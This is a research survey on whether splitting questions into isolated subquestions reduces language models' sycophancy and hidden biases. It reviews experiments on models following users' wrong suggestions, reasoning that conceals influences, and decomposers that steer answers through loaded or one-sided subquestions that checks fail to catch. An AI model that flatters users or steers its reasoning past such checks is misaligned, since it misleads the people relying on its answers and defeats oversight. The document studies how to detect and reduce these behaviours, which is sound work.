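Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran the first substantial test of whether isolation reduces bias. They gave 1,200 questions, 300 from each of four sets, to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. Two sets had yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, one had elementary science questions, and the last had questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

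The researchers compared factored decomposition with *chain of thought* (ordinary step-by-step reasoning) and with decomposition in one context. The table also includes a baseline in which the model saw worked examples but answered without reasoning. The first column of figures gives accuracy in per cent, and the other two give the change in percentage points after the researchers added a cue.

| Method | Accuracy without a cue | User suggests a wrong answer | Correct option is "A" in every example |
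|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 79.7 | −16.6 | −7.1 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | −21.3 | −1.2 |
| Decomposition in one context | 85.6 | −29.1 | −2.8 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8 | −9.2 | +2.1 |

When the user suggested a wrong answer, factored decomposition lost less than half as much accuracy as chain of thought. Decomposition in one context lost more accuracy than both of these methods and the baseline with no reasoning. Evidently, splitting a question into parts gave no protection while the suggestion remained in the context.

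Factored decomposition was also 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought when there was no cue. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often users suggest wrong answers. If a fraction *f* of questions come with a wrong suggestion and the rest come with none, factored decomposition is more accurate when

81.8 − 9.2*f* > 86.0 − 21.3*f*

which means when *f* is above about 35%. That is a lot of wrong suggestions, and the calculation leaves out correct ones, which would probably help the method that follows them more. However, accuracy isn't the only reason to decompose a question. Someone who wants to check the reasoning may accept a few more errors in return for steps that don't secretly follow the user.

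The other cue, worked examples whose correct option is always "A", is a weak test of isolation. It barely affected any of the methods that used reasoning, so there was almost no bias to remove. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise. They had excluded questions whose correct answer was "A", which halved the usable questions in the two yes-or-no sets. Their headline figure for factored decomposition, an average loss of 3.6 points, combines this apparent gain with the 9.2-point loss, so the 9.2-point figure is a better guide to what happens when a user expresses an opinion.

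We also can't attribute the whole difference between 29.1 and 9.2 points to isolation, because the two kinds of decomposition had different final steps. When the whole decomposition took place in one context, the final prompt asked only for the most likely answer given the text so far. In factored decomposition, the recomposer was instructed to defer to the subanswers, which might have reduced the influence of the user's suggestion even without isolation.

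### Where the remaining 9.2 points could come from

If the answerer never saw the suggestion, the remaining loss must have come through the decomposer, the recomposer or both. The decomposer saw the question with the user's suggestion attached. The recomposer also received the original question, but the recomposition prompts in the appendix show only questions without a suggestion, so it is unclear whether the researchers removed the suggestion before this stage. If they did, the whole 9.2-point loss came through the decomposer, but if they didn't, some or all of it could have come through the recomposer.

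The study's researchers read samples of the reasoning and never found one that mentioned the user's suggestion. The decomposer therefore probably didn't often write subquestions like "The user thinks the answer is B. Is it?", but this doesn't rule out loaded wording or a one-sided selection of subquestions.

They also inserted a mistake into one reasoning step and checked whether the final answer changed. It did for 33.6% of questions with factored decomposition, compared with 9.6% for chain of thought. The recomposer was therefore using the subanswers, which leaves less room for it to follow the user's suggestion regardless of their content. But the subanswers occasionally supported more than one option, and a recomposer that had seen the suggestion could have used it to choose between them.

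A method can reduce bias and still leave a lot of it, as a separate test in the appendix shows. Users introduced themselves and their views before asking about philosophy, politics or research on language technology. A model that ignored those views would disagree with the user half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of its answers with factored decomposition, 4.7% with chain of thought and 5.2% with decomposition in one context.

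Radhakrishnan and colleagues advise against reading this result as another success for isolation. The model was openly trying to work out what the user would want to hear. With factored decomposition, it probably failed because it phrased its subquestions badly, so the isolated answerer couldn't infer the user's views. A decomposer that wrote better subquestions might have followed the user's views more often.

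### A newer test on social-bias questions

Luo and colleagues built their own version of factored decomposition in 2026 and tried it on 100 questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. In one question, two women are on a conference panel. One uses a wheelchair and is taking notes, while the other has blonde hair and is confidently answering questions. The model has to identify which woman knew the material or answer that it can't tell.

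For each piece of information in a question, the researchers measured how much changing it affected the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cited it as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a score of 1 means the explanations most often cite the information that mattered most. The table gives the scores with 90% credible intervals. Some intervals extend above 1, the maximum for a correlation, presumably because of how the researchers estimated them.

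| Model | Untreated | Isolated subquestions | Removal method | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 (0.61–0.96) | 0.83 (0.66–1.00) | 0.79 (0.60–0.96) | 0.89 (0.72–1.06) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 (0.54–0.94) | 0.78 (0.60–0.95) | 0.80 (0.60–0.99) | 0.84 (0.67–1.02) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 (0.38–0.83) | 0.72 (0.51–0.91) | 0.82 (0.56–1.06) | 0.80 (0.59–1.00) |

Isolation raised the score for all three models, but by much less than the width of the intervals. A second measure tests whether an explanation helps another model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. Isolation slightly raised the two Qwen models' scores on this measure and lowered Gemma's, again with overlapping intervals. The results are consistent with a modest benefit from isolation or with none.

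The researchers also counted hidden influences, which are pieces of information that affected the answer much more than the explanations implied. Qwen3.5-27B had 12 when untreated. Isolating the subquestions didn't reduce that number, while the removal method halved it to 6. These counts are small and have no uncertainty intervals, and the researchers' scale can exaggerate an influence when nothing in the question matters much. Still, the counts fit what we would expect if the decomposer were the source of the problem, because it still receives the whole question, including who uses the wheelchair.

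A worked example in the prompts suggests how a stereotype could get through. It describes two coworkers, one of whom fixed the hardest fault in a system while the other kept asking for help with routine tasks. The original question asks who is the stronger engineer and allows the answer "Not enough information". The sample decomposition is a single subquestion asking which of the two shows stronger ability. It correctly omits the coworkers' genders, but it also omits the "Not enough information" option. The recomposer must then treat the reply as verified. In the conference question, a decomposer influenced by the wheelchair could similarly ask whether someone who takes notes or someone who answers confidently knows the material better. The answerer would not know about the wheelchair, but would probably still choose the woman who doesn't use one.

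### Removing what the explanation doesn't credit

The removal method takes a different approach to hidden influences:

1. A second model lists the separate pieces of information in the question.
2. The main model answers and explains its answer, and the second model decides which pieces the explanation credits.
3. The second model deletes every piece that the explanation doesn't credit.
4. The main model answers the shortened question in a new context.

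If the main model blames the update without mentioning the manager's remark, the remark is removed and the model has to answer again without it. Information that the explanation doesn't cite therefore can't affect the final answer, provided that the second model makes no mistakes and the main model's explanation cites the same information both times.

The method worked well on ordinary questions with a hint attached, raising the correlation between real and credited influence from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Luo and colleagues didn't try isolated subquestions on these questions, so they don't provide a newer figure to compare with the 9.2-point loss from 2023.

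On the social-bias questions, removal cut Gemma's hidden influences from 19 to 10 but raised Qwen3.5-9B's from 15 to 16. Qwen's explanations varied more from run to run, so the method kept deleting different things. Using isolated subquestions to answer both the original and the shortened question reduced Qwen's count to 6, which suggests that the two methods can complement each other.

Removal also makes the answer match the explanation, but not necessarily the evidence. If the explanation includes "the manager suspects the update, and that seems right", the manager's remark counts as credited and stays in the question. The method also deletes everything the explanation omits, which is a more serious problem for an investigation. Suppose the question includes a report that servers without the update failed too, and the model's explanation attributes the failures to the update without mentioning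 the report. The method would delete the report, and the model would then answer without the best evidence against its conclusion. This matters less in the researchers' examples, where the uncredited information is often something like gender that shouldn't affect the answer.

### What the answerer loses

Isolation hides the manager's opinion from the answerer, but it also hides that the cause is disputed, which makes a false premise harder to challenge.

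Radhakrishnan and colleagues give an example of this that involves no hint from a user. The question is "When should you watch out for vampires?", and one option is that nobody should, because vampires aren't real. The decomposer began each of its first three subquestions with "According to common folklore and mythology", then asked when, given the answers, you should watch out for vampires. The answerer replied "During a new moon", and the recomposer chose the option about watching out for them in dark places. An answerer that had seen the original options would have known that "you shouldn't" was a possible answer, but it might still have been wrong, since decomposition in a single context also got this question wrong.

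Isolation also lets the decomposer control which facts the answerer sees, because each subquestion has to make sense by itself. The decomposer could write, "All the servers that received Monday's update failed on Tuesday. Is the update a likely cause?" and leave out that every other server failed too. In a single context, the answerer could have found that fact in the manager's original message.

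The 2023 prompt tells the decomposer to quote relevant passages in full, which gives the answerer more information but could pass on a biasing remark. Luo and colleagues tell it to include only the facts that each subquestion needs, which keeps out irrelevant details but leaves the decomposer to judge what is relevant. Giving every answerer the same evidence, such as the complete server logs, would avoid choosing between these approaches, as long as the decomposer didn't select that evidence.

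Even a decomposer that tries to hide a cue may still reveal it. Christian and Mazor let models send questions to a fresh copy of themselves, which is close to what a decomposer does. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either explicitly in the questions it sent, but 33% of them still revealed the person's gender through pronouns such as "she". For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 78%. Sometimes a model sent the background without the question, as if its copy could see the earlier conversation.

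### Separate calls to the same model

Isolation doesn't remove beliefs that come from training. If a decomposer suspects the update because it was trained on many accounts of botched updates, an answerer built on the same model was trained on them too, so its agreement provides little independent support.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked twelve models to check answers against yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a piece of code passes a particular test. Most of the models were more lenient with their own code. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the code was its own rather than an unrelated model's. GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, so this ratio compares two low error rates.

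On a set of instruction-following tasks, checking criteria one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than checking them all at once, perhaps because a narrow question makes it easier to excuse a failure. A majority vote among models from five families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

This is only suggestive, because favouring one's own code isn't the same as sharing a belief about what causes outages. Still, it makes using a different company's model as the answerer reasonable. That won't help if both models have the same misconception, and Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some extent, through similar training data or training on each other's outputs.

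### Hiding the cue from the decomposer or the recomposer

If isolation still lets the decomposer and the recomposer see the manager's remark, a developer could hide it from them too. Hiding it from the decomposer prevents it from affecting which subquestions the decomposer asks, how it words them, and when it stops. This should help most with models like the two from OpenAI in Xiao and Yu's experiment, which followed a user's wrong guess mainly because they didn't retrieve the evidence against it.

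Hiding the remark from the recomposer is easier, because the recomposer needs only the question, the possible answers and the subanswers. This should help with models that find contrary evidence but still side with the user. In their experiment with disputes, Christian and Mazor tested a setup much like a recomposer that can see the cue. They gave each model the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's, then asked for a final answer. GPT-4.1 agreed with the copy 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 94% and 89%. The bias was much smaller than with instructions alone, but some remained when a model knew what the user wanted, even though the subanswer was unbiased.

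Hiding the cue only from the recomposer also keeps the recomposer from knowing that the manager's suspicion may have shaped the subquestions. A very careful recomposer could use that knowledge to discount a one-sided list. But current models seem more likely to be swayed by the cue than to correct for it, so hiding it is probably still better.

The simplest option is to delete the remark before the process starts, so that no stage sees it and isolation isn't needed to guard against it. But someone has to recognise the cue first, and a model that does the deleting will have seen it. A remark may also contain useful evidence, such as "I think it was the update, because the same thing happened in testing". And even with the opinion deleted, the question "Did Monday's update cause Tuesday's outage?" still names the update as the suspect. The decomposer needs the question, so isolation remains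 useful for cues like this.

### An experiment to locate the remaining bias

Researchers could measure each stage's contribution with a *factorial* experiment, which tests every combination of two or more conditions. They would run the same questions through four versions of the pipeline, varying whether the decomposer sees a wrong hint and whether the recomposer does. The answerer would never see it. The accuracies in this table are invented:

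| | Recomposer doesn't see the hint | Recomposer sees the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer doesn't see the hint | 82% | 80% |
| Decomposer sees the hint | 77% | 73% |

Showing the hint only to the decomposer lowers the score by 5 points, and showing it only to the recomposer lowers it by 2. Showing it to both lowers the score by 9, which is 2 more than the separate losses combined. Statisticians call this extra loss an *interaction*. It could arise if a biased list of subquestions makes the evidence look nearly balanced, so that a slight bias in the recomposer is enough to change the answer. The 2023 study measured something like the total loss, but it did not test showing the hint to only one of the two, so its results can't be used to divide that loss.

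Adding a third condition, whether the answerer sees the hint, would make eight versions. This would measure the benefit of isolation directly, because the prompts and the recomposer's instructions could stay the same.

The researchers should save each set of subquestions and subanswers, then give the same set to the recomposer with and without the hint. Otherwise, random differences between sets would make the recomposer's effect harder to measure. The approach resembles *causal mediation analysis*, which divides a hint's effect into a part that passes through the written reasoning and a part that reaches the answer directly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies this analysis to ordinary step-by-step reasoning and finds that some of the effect can pass through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. In a decomposition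 pipeline, the part that passes through the saved set comes from the decomposer, and the direct part comes from the recomposer.

To separate the effects of wording and selection, someone who hasn't seen the hint could rewrite the decomposer's subquestions in neutral language, without changing what they ask about, and give the new versions to the answerer. Any loss that disappears was caused by the wording, and the rest came from the choice of subquestions or the facts they include.

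The experiment would need to be fairly large. With 1,200 separate questions in each version and accuracy of around 80%, the margin of error is about 3 points for the difference between two versions and about 4.5 points for the interaction, so a 2-point interaction would be too small to detect reliably. Using the same questions in every version should reduce these margins, as would running each question several times.

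A test that changes only the hint, like this one, would miss a bias that comes from training or from the question's mention of the update. To detect that bias, researchers would have to change the question, for example by asking whether a surge in traffic caused the outage, and check whether the decomposer still investigates the update as thoroughly.

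## Checking the wording of each subquestion

An answerer in an isolated context can't tell whether a subquestion's premise is in dispute, so someone or something else has to check the wording first. The usual automated check has three steps:

1. **Extract.** A model lists what the question takes for granted.
2. **Verify.** A model judges whether each item on the list is true, often with documents or a web search to help.
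3. **Rewrite or reject.** If an item fails, the system rewrites the question so that it no longer depends on that item, or refuses to pass it on.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) trace this approach to a 2021 paper and test several versions of it in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. In their basic version, the extraction prompt tells the model that every question has at least one presupposition, and the verification prompt allows only "true" or "false" as a reply.

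### The check applied to the outage

For "Which part of the update triggered the outage?", the extraction step should produce roughly this list:

- The company installed an update.
- There was an outage.
- Some part of the update triggered the outage.

The manager's question already contains the first two. The third is what the manager wants to find out, so a verifier that can reply only "true" or "false" has to settle the investigation in one word. If it guesses "true", the loaded question passes with what looks like independent approval, and if it guesses "false", it clears the update without evidence.

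A verifier for subquestions therefore needs a third reply, "not established". It should also apply a different standard, which is whether the original question or an earlier subanswer already supports the premise. It has to see the original question and the earlier subanswers to judge this, but it doesn't need to see the manager's opinion.

The simplest rewrite is "Did any part of the update trigger the outage? If so, which part?" This removes the presupposition, but the first question is nearly the manager's original one, so the decomposition has made no progress. A better fix is probably to return the subquestion to the decomposer, name the unsupported premise, and ask for subquestions that would test it.

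### How much rewriting helps

Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, measured the effect of rewriting on a related task, deciding whether a document supports a claim. One of their examples is the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. A model might turn this into "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" The rewriting step replaces that with three questions: whether there was an Oscar in 1928, whether a Bollywood film won it if so, and which film that was. (The first Oscars were in 1929.)

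The method skips the verification step and asks a model to rewrite every question. A reasoning model then receives the claim, the document and all the questions, and gives a verdict. It uses the questions to guide its reasoning, and no separate model answers them.

The researchers tested QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and o4-mini on 5,073 biomedical claims from the BioNLI dataset, a balanced sample of 300 of those claims, and 358 Wikipedia claims from the WICE dataset. They used three versions of the final prompt. MiniCheck is adapted from earlier work, while SG1 and SG2 are the researchers' own and contain nearly the same instructions in a different order. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones.

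The table separates the two gains for QwQ-32B, in percentage points.

| Dataset and prompt | Score without questions | Gain from adding questions | Further gain from rewriting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, SG2 | 73.7 | +2.8 | 0.0 |
| BioNLI, SG1 | 72.3 | +4.4 | +1.0 |
| BioNLI, MiniCheck | 77.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| BioNLI sample, SG2 | 69.1 | +3.5 | +0.9 |
| BioNLI sample, SG1 | 68.4 | +5.7 | +0.9 |
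| BioNLI sample, MiniCheck | 73.3 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| WICE, SG2 | 76.4 | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| WICE, SG1 | 73.4 | +4.8 | −1.8 |
| WICE, MiniCheck | 80.7 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Adding questions raised the score by 3.0 points on average, and rewriting them added only another 0.3. The paper describes the benefit of removing presuppositions as consistent across all settings, but on WICE rewriting made the results worse with two of the three prompts. Neither step helped on a further set of claims averaging only eight words, presumably because there was little to split up.

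Rewriting helped o4-mini more on the 300-claim sample, where it added 1.3 to 3.5 points. Nearly all of this gain came from rejecting more unsupported claims. Accuracy on those rose by 4 to 8 points, while accuracy on supported claims fell by at most one point. This is the improvement we would hope for if the original questions had been leading the model to accept too many claims. But on WICE, rewriting again slightly lowered o4-mini's score with two of the three prompts.

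One extra experiment is closer to a decomposition pipeline, because the researchers added a step that answers the questions before the model gives its verdict. The added step usually lowered accuracy, and they suspect that errors in the answers carried through to the verdict. Even with this step, rewriting still raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points, depending on the prompt. On 300 claims that is only about six to ten more correct verdicts, which is encouraging but not strong evidence.

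The rewriting also didn't always remove the presuppositions. In one published example, five questions about a hormone disorder became 20, including all five originals. One of the originals was "What causes the ACTH hypersecretion in DM?", which assumes that patients with the disease produce too much of the hormone. The new questions included "Does DM exist?", which nobody doubted, and "If it is expressed in a specific location, where is that?", which an answerer that sees only one question at a time couldn't interpret. The reasoning model skipped several of the 20 and reached the wrong verdict.

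Roy Dipta and Ferraro also report that their questions covered about 89% of subclaims when o4-mini wrote them and 87% when QwQ-32B did. WICE lists the subclaims that make up each claim, and another language model judged whether answering the questions would be enough to verify or refute each subclaim. Questions that cover every part of a claim may still fail to bring out the evidence against it, and a question can cover a subclaim while presupposing something.

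### False alarms

How a check treats sound questions matters as much as how it treats faulty ones, because a check that rejected every premise would never miss a faulty question. Wang and colleagues found that methods that caught more false presuppositions generally also challenged more true ones. The table shows this for Gemini 3 Flash on questions about cancer, answered without outside documents. It gives the percentage of replies that earned the top score, which required fully correcting a false presupposition or, on a sound question, answering without challenging the premise.

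| Method | Question with a false presupposition | Sound question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question directly | 29% | 100% |
| Extract presuppositions and verify each | 57% | 63% |
| First ask whether the question contains a false assumption | 92% | 5% |

The same model can accept a false premise when asked a question and reject a true one when asked to look for errors.

To find out which step was at fault, Wang and colleagues gave models a correct list of each question's presuppositions and asked them only to judge whether each one was true. They used Syn-QA2, a dataset whose faulty questions were made by swapping names in real facts, as in "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" With web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly judged 93.7% of the false presuppositions and 76.3% of the true ones. On the cancer questions, also with web search, it correctly judged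 96% of the false ones and 31% of the true ones. The smaller models they tested were mostly much worse on true presuppositions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that verifiers tend to reject whatever they can't prove. No web search will turn up a company's server logs, so a verifier without them might reject nearly every premise about the outage, including the true ones.

Whether someone should believe a flag also depends on how common false presuppositions are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot and judged that about 13% contained a false presupposition. A second round of labels agreed with the first 85% of the time. Because the sample is small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%.

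As an illustration, suppose that 13% of subquestions contain a false presupposition, and that the verifier performs as Gemini 3 Flash did on Syn-QA2. It then flags 93.7% of the faulty subquestions and 23.7% of the sound ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

(0.13 × 0.937) / (0.13 × 0.937 + 0.87 × 0.237) ≈ 0.37

Of 1,000 subquestions, the verifier would correctly flag about 122 and wrongly flag about 206. It would miss only eight, so a pass would be much more informative than a flag.

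This calculation assumes each question has one presupposition, but most have several. If each sound question had three and the verifier's errors were independent, the verifier would wrongly flag 56% of sound questions, and only about one in five of its flags would be correct.

A decomposer that steers the answer would change these figures by changing how often false presuppositions occur:

| Subquestions with a false presupposition | Flags that are correct |
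|---|---|
| 2% | 7% |
| 13% | 37% |
| 50% | 80% |

Most flags are right when the decomposer steers mainly through loaded wording, because false premises are then common. If it steers through its choice of neutral questions instead, false premises are rare and nearly every flag is a false alarm. A reviewer who got used to dismissing false alarms might also dismiss the few flags that mattered. Training a decomposer to avoid flags could also let steering go unnoticed, since it might learn to favour an answer in ways that the check doesn't look for.

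False alarms can also bias the final answer. Suppose an earlier subanswer establishes that servers without the update failed too, and the decomposer generates the subquestion "Why did the servers without the update fail?" The premise is true, but if the verifier wrongly rejects it and the system deletes the subquestion, the system loses an answer that might have revealed the real cause and ruled out the update.

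It is better to rewrite or query a flagged subquestion before rejecting it. An unnecessary rewrite usually takes an extra call or two, but wrongly deleting a question may deprive the pipeline of its best evidence.

### Asking the question the other way round

A tester can also ask the same subquestion in neutral or opposite wording and compare the answers. Each version goes in a separate call so that the answerer can't see its earlier reply and stay consistent with it. If the answerer says yes to "Wasn't the update the cause?" but no to "Did the update cause the outage?", the wording probably influenced at least one of the replies. The tester should repeat each version several times, because a model's answers can vary even when the wording stays the same.

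This *reversal check* works best on suggestive questions. It can miss loaded ones, because negating a question normally leaves its presupposition in place. "Did the fault in the update affect the database?" and "Did the fault in the update leave the database alone?" both assume that the update had a fault. An answerer who replies "yes" to one and "no" to the other is consistent, but has accepted that premise both times.

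The reversed version of a loaded question has to change the premise. For example, "Which part of the update triggered the outage?" could become "Which event other than the update triggered the outage?" If the answerer answers "the database settings" to the first and "a surge in traffic" to the second, it is probably accepting whatever premise it receives.

A model may give inconsistent replies because it favours the word "yes" or "no", even when the wording isn't leading. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey questions, and found that they leaned towards "no" instead. In English, turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question increased the number of replies equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. All but one of the models still leaned towards "no" when asked whether they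 disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement.

Models don't always lean that way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". Lachenmaier and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o and Mistral-7B lean towards "yes".

*FramingQA* (2026) uses a design that can distinguish this problem from leading wording. Each question names either the correct answer or a wrong one, and appears in both a plain and a negated form. Negating the question reverses the correct reply without changing which answer the question names. For the outage, this design gives four questions, and the table shows how three answerers would reply to them.

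| Question | Always says no | Accepts whichever cause the question names | Believes only the update was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that the update caused the outage? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it false that the update caused the outage? | No | No | No |
| Is it true that a traffic surge caused the outage? | No | Yes | No |
| Is it false that a traffic surge caused the outage? | No | No | Yes |

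Asking only the first and third questions would reveal that the first two answerers are unreliable, but asking the full set also shows why. The third answerer passes because its replies are consistent, even if it is wrong about the update. Any such error might come from its training or from a document that the decomposer selected.

A tester who tries only one wording of a question could greatly overestimate or underestimate an answerer's bias. *DeFrame* (2026) found that positive and negative framings of a question gave substantially different measurements of a model's social bias.

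### Classifiers for leading questions

A third approach is to train or prompt a model to recognise leading questions directly. Much of this work concerns interviews with children who may have been abused, where a leading question can produce a false report.

In *Automated Question Type Coding of Forensic Interviews and Trial Testimony*, Szojka, Yashraj and Lyon (2025) trained a language model to classify questions, using a collection of 351,920 utterances from real interviews and trials. The model sorted new utterances into broad invitations to talk, "wh-" questions, questions that offer options such as yes or no, and remarks that weren't questions. It agreed with human coders 95% of the time. When experienced coders reviewed the disagreements without knowing which label was whose, they chose the model's label more often than the original coders'.

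But this measures how well the model recognises a question's form, and the researchers didn't try to identify suggestive questions separately. Their example is "how did he touch you?", which is suggestive if the child hasn't mentioned any touching but would be a reasonable follow-up if the child had. Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing* likewise explains that any type of question can be leading if it includes information the child hasn't provided.

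In *AI avatar tells you what happened*, Haginoya, Ibe and colleagues (2023) attempted the harder task for a system that trains interviewers with simulated children. Two of the system's 11 question types closely match the distinction between loaded and suggestive wording. Questions of both types signal the expected answer, but only one type does so by assuming details the child hasn't mentioned.

The classifier was trained on 8,754 Japanese questions. It matched human coders' labels for the exact question type only 52% of the time, and 72% of the time when separating recommended questions from the rest. It relied mainly on short sequences of characters, plus a list of suggestive keywords, so a current language model would probably do considerably better.

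In a more recent study, *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find leading questions in ten-turn excerpts from interviews that AI systems had conducted. They counted a question as leading if it suggested an expected answer, contained an assumption or otherwise steered the reply. Three people with experience in qualitative research labelled the same 100 excerpts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement among the experts was 0.68, and agreement between the model and their median judgement was 0.70.

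The model therefore agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with one another. That makes it a reasonable first filter, but the experts often disagreed, and the figure doesn't show how many sound questions the model wrongly labelled as leading. The figure also combines loaded and suggestive questions, which need different fixes. Double-barrelled questions came under a separate measure of unclear wording, where the model's agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.60.

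The model also had the preceding conversation, so it could often see whether the person had already supplied the detail in a question. A classifier for subquestions would need the original question and the earlier subanswers for the same reason. Without them, "Why did the update make those servers fail?" might be a loaded question or a sensible next step.

### A one-sided list that passes

The biased list from the first outage example, which covers timing, other changes and whether servers with the update failed, would pass all of these checks. Its only presuppositions are that some servers got the update and that there was an outage, which everyone accepts. If a tester reverses the last question to "Did servers with the update stay up?", the answerer will still report that they failed. A good classifier should find no leading wording because there is none. Rewording the questions wouldn't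 add the missing one about servers without the update.

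## Checking a whole set of subquestions for omissions and one-sided selection

A missing question has no wording to check, so a reviewer has to notice that it isn't there. People are bad at this, even when they know the subject well or know that their evidence covers only one side.

### Why reviewers miss omissions

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged on each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. The cases from those branches now belonged under "all other problems", but the mechanics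 raised their estimate for that category by only half as much as they should have, and people who weren't mechanics did much worse. If the missing branches accounted for 40 cases, for example, the mechanics in effect moved 20 of them to "all other problems" and attributed the other 20 to the specific causes still listed.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by an incomplete tree but still didn't fully adjust for what was missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this bias. Roughly, people may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure what "all other" includes, or may assume the tree covers everything important. All three could apply to a list of subquestions. An engineer who reads a list about the update and the traffic may give those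 two causes too much weight and a power failure too little.

A list can also mislead by dividing one cause more finely than another. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, describe a more general pattern, in which spelling out the components of a hypothesis usually makes people think it more probable, and spelling out the components of its rivals makes them think it less probable. A decomposer that favours the update as the explanation could therefore steer the answer without omitting anything, by asking separately about the update's database settings, login code and memory use, then asking once whether "anything else" went wrong.

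Knowing that evidence is one-sided doesn't solve the problem. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short summaries of legal disputes. Some students also received one side's arguments, and others received both sides'. The students then predicted how many of 20 fellow students, acting as jurors with both sides' arguments, had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly reminded students with one-sided arguments that the jurors had more information. The missing arguments should have been easy to imagine, because they added no facts to the summary and were fairly predictable from it.

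| Arguments the students received | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, six written cases | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, two videotaped cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides' | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

The predictions leaned towards whichever side the students had heard. In the written cases, this bias was largest when both sides had strong, evenly matched arguments. People would also most want a careful decomposition in such disputes.

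One-sided evidence also made the students slightly more confident. In the written cases, the range they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes was 10.4 votes wide on average when they saw one side's arguments and 11.1 when they saw both. One-sided evidence didn't make their predictions more accurate, and predictions based on only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues think confidence depends mainly on how consistent the evidence is. If so, three subanswers that all point to the update may convince a reviewer more than the same three plus one that conflicts with them.

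In another experiment, one extra question removed more than half of the bias. Half the students first rated whether they expected the unseen arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between predictions based on the plaintiff's arguments and those based on the defendant's was 2.7 votes for these students, compared with 7.1 for the rest. On average they rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so the larger bias in the other group probably came from not thinking about that side at all. A reviewer of subquestions could similarly write down, before reading the verdict, what a sceptic would have asked and what the answers might be. This may work less well than it did for the students, who knew exactly which side was missing, because someone reading a list of neutral subquestions may not realise that anything is missing.

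Automated checks could help catch a decomposer that steers the answer through its choice of subquestions. Researchers have already counted words, audited decompositions for validity and used a model to judge searches, but not for this purpose. Three other checks are still proposals: reversing the hint, guessing the favoured answer, and adding a second decomposer. Theory or results from related tasks support them so far.

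### Counting words

The easiest check is to compare the words in the subquestions with those in the original question. In *Text Modular Networks*, Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) generated many decompositions to train a decomposer and filtered out bad ones using three counts, all of which ignore common words such as "the".

- **Words added** is the number of words in the subquestions that appear in neither the original question nor an earlier subanswer, divided by the number of words in the original question.
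- **Words uncovered** is the share of the original question's words that no subquestion contains.
- **Subanswers unused** is the number of subanswers that share no word with a later subquestion or the final answer.

They kept a decomposition only if the first two figures were each below 0.3 and totalled less than 0.4, and if every subanswer was used. These rules catch irrelevant details. For example, given the question "When was the 44th US President born?", a model might ask "Who was the 44th President from Hawaii?", which adds "Hawaii", a word the original question gives no reason to include.

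The rules work badly on the outage question. "Did Monday's software update cause Tuesday's outage?" has six words that count. The fair list of subquestions adds about six more ("reach", "servers", "begin", "changed", "times" and "fail") and leaves out "Monday", "software", "cause" and "Tuesday".

| Subquestions | Words added | Words uncovered | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair list, which asks about servers without the update | 1.00 | 0.67 | No |
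| Biased list, which asks only about servers with it | 1.00 | 0.67 | No |
| "What in Monday's software update was the cause of Tuesday's outage?" | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The loaded question gets a perfect score because it only rearranges the manager's words. The fair and biased lists get the same score because they differ only in "without" and "also", which a filter for common words would probably remove. A new line of inquiry nearly always needs new words, so these limits penalise the questions most likely to reveal another cause.

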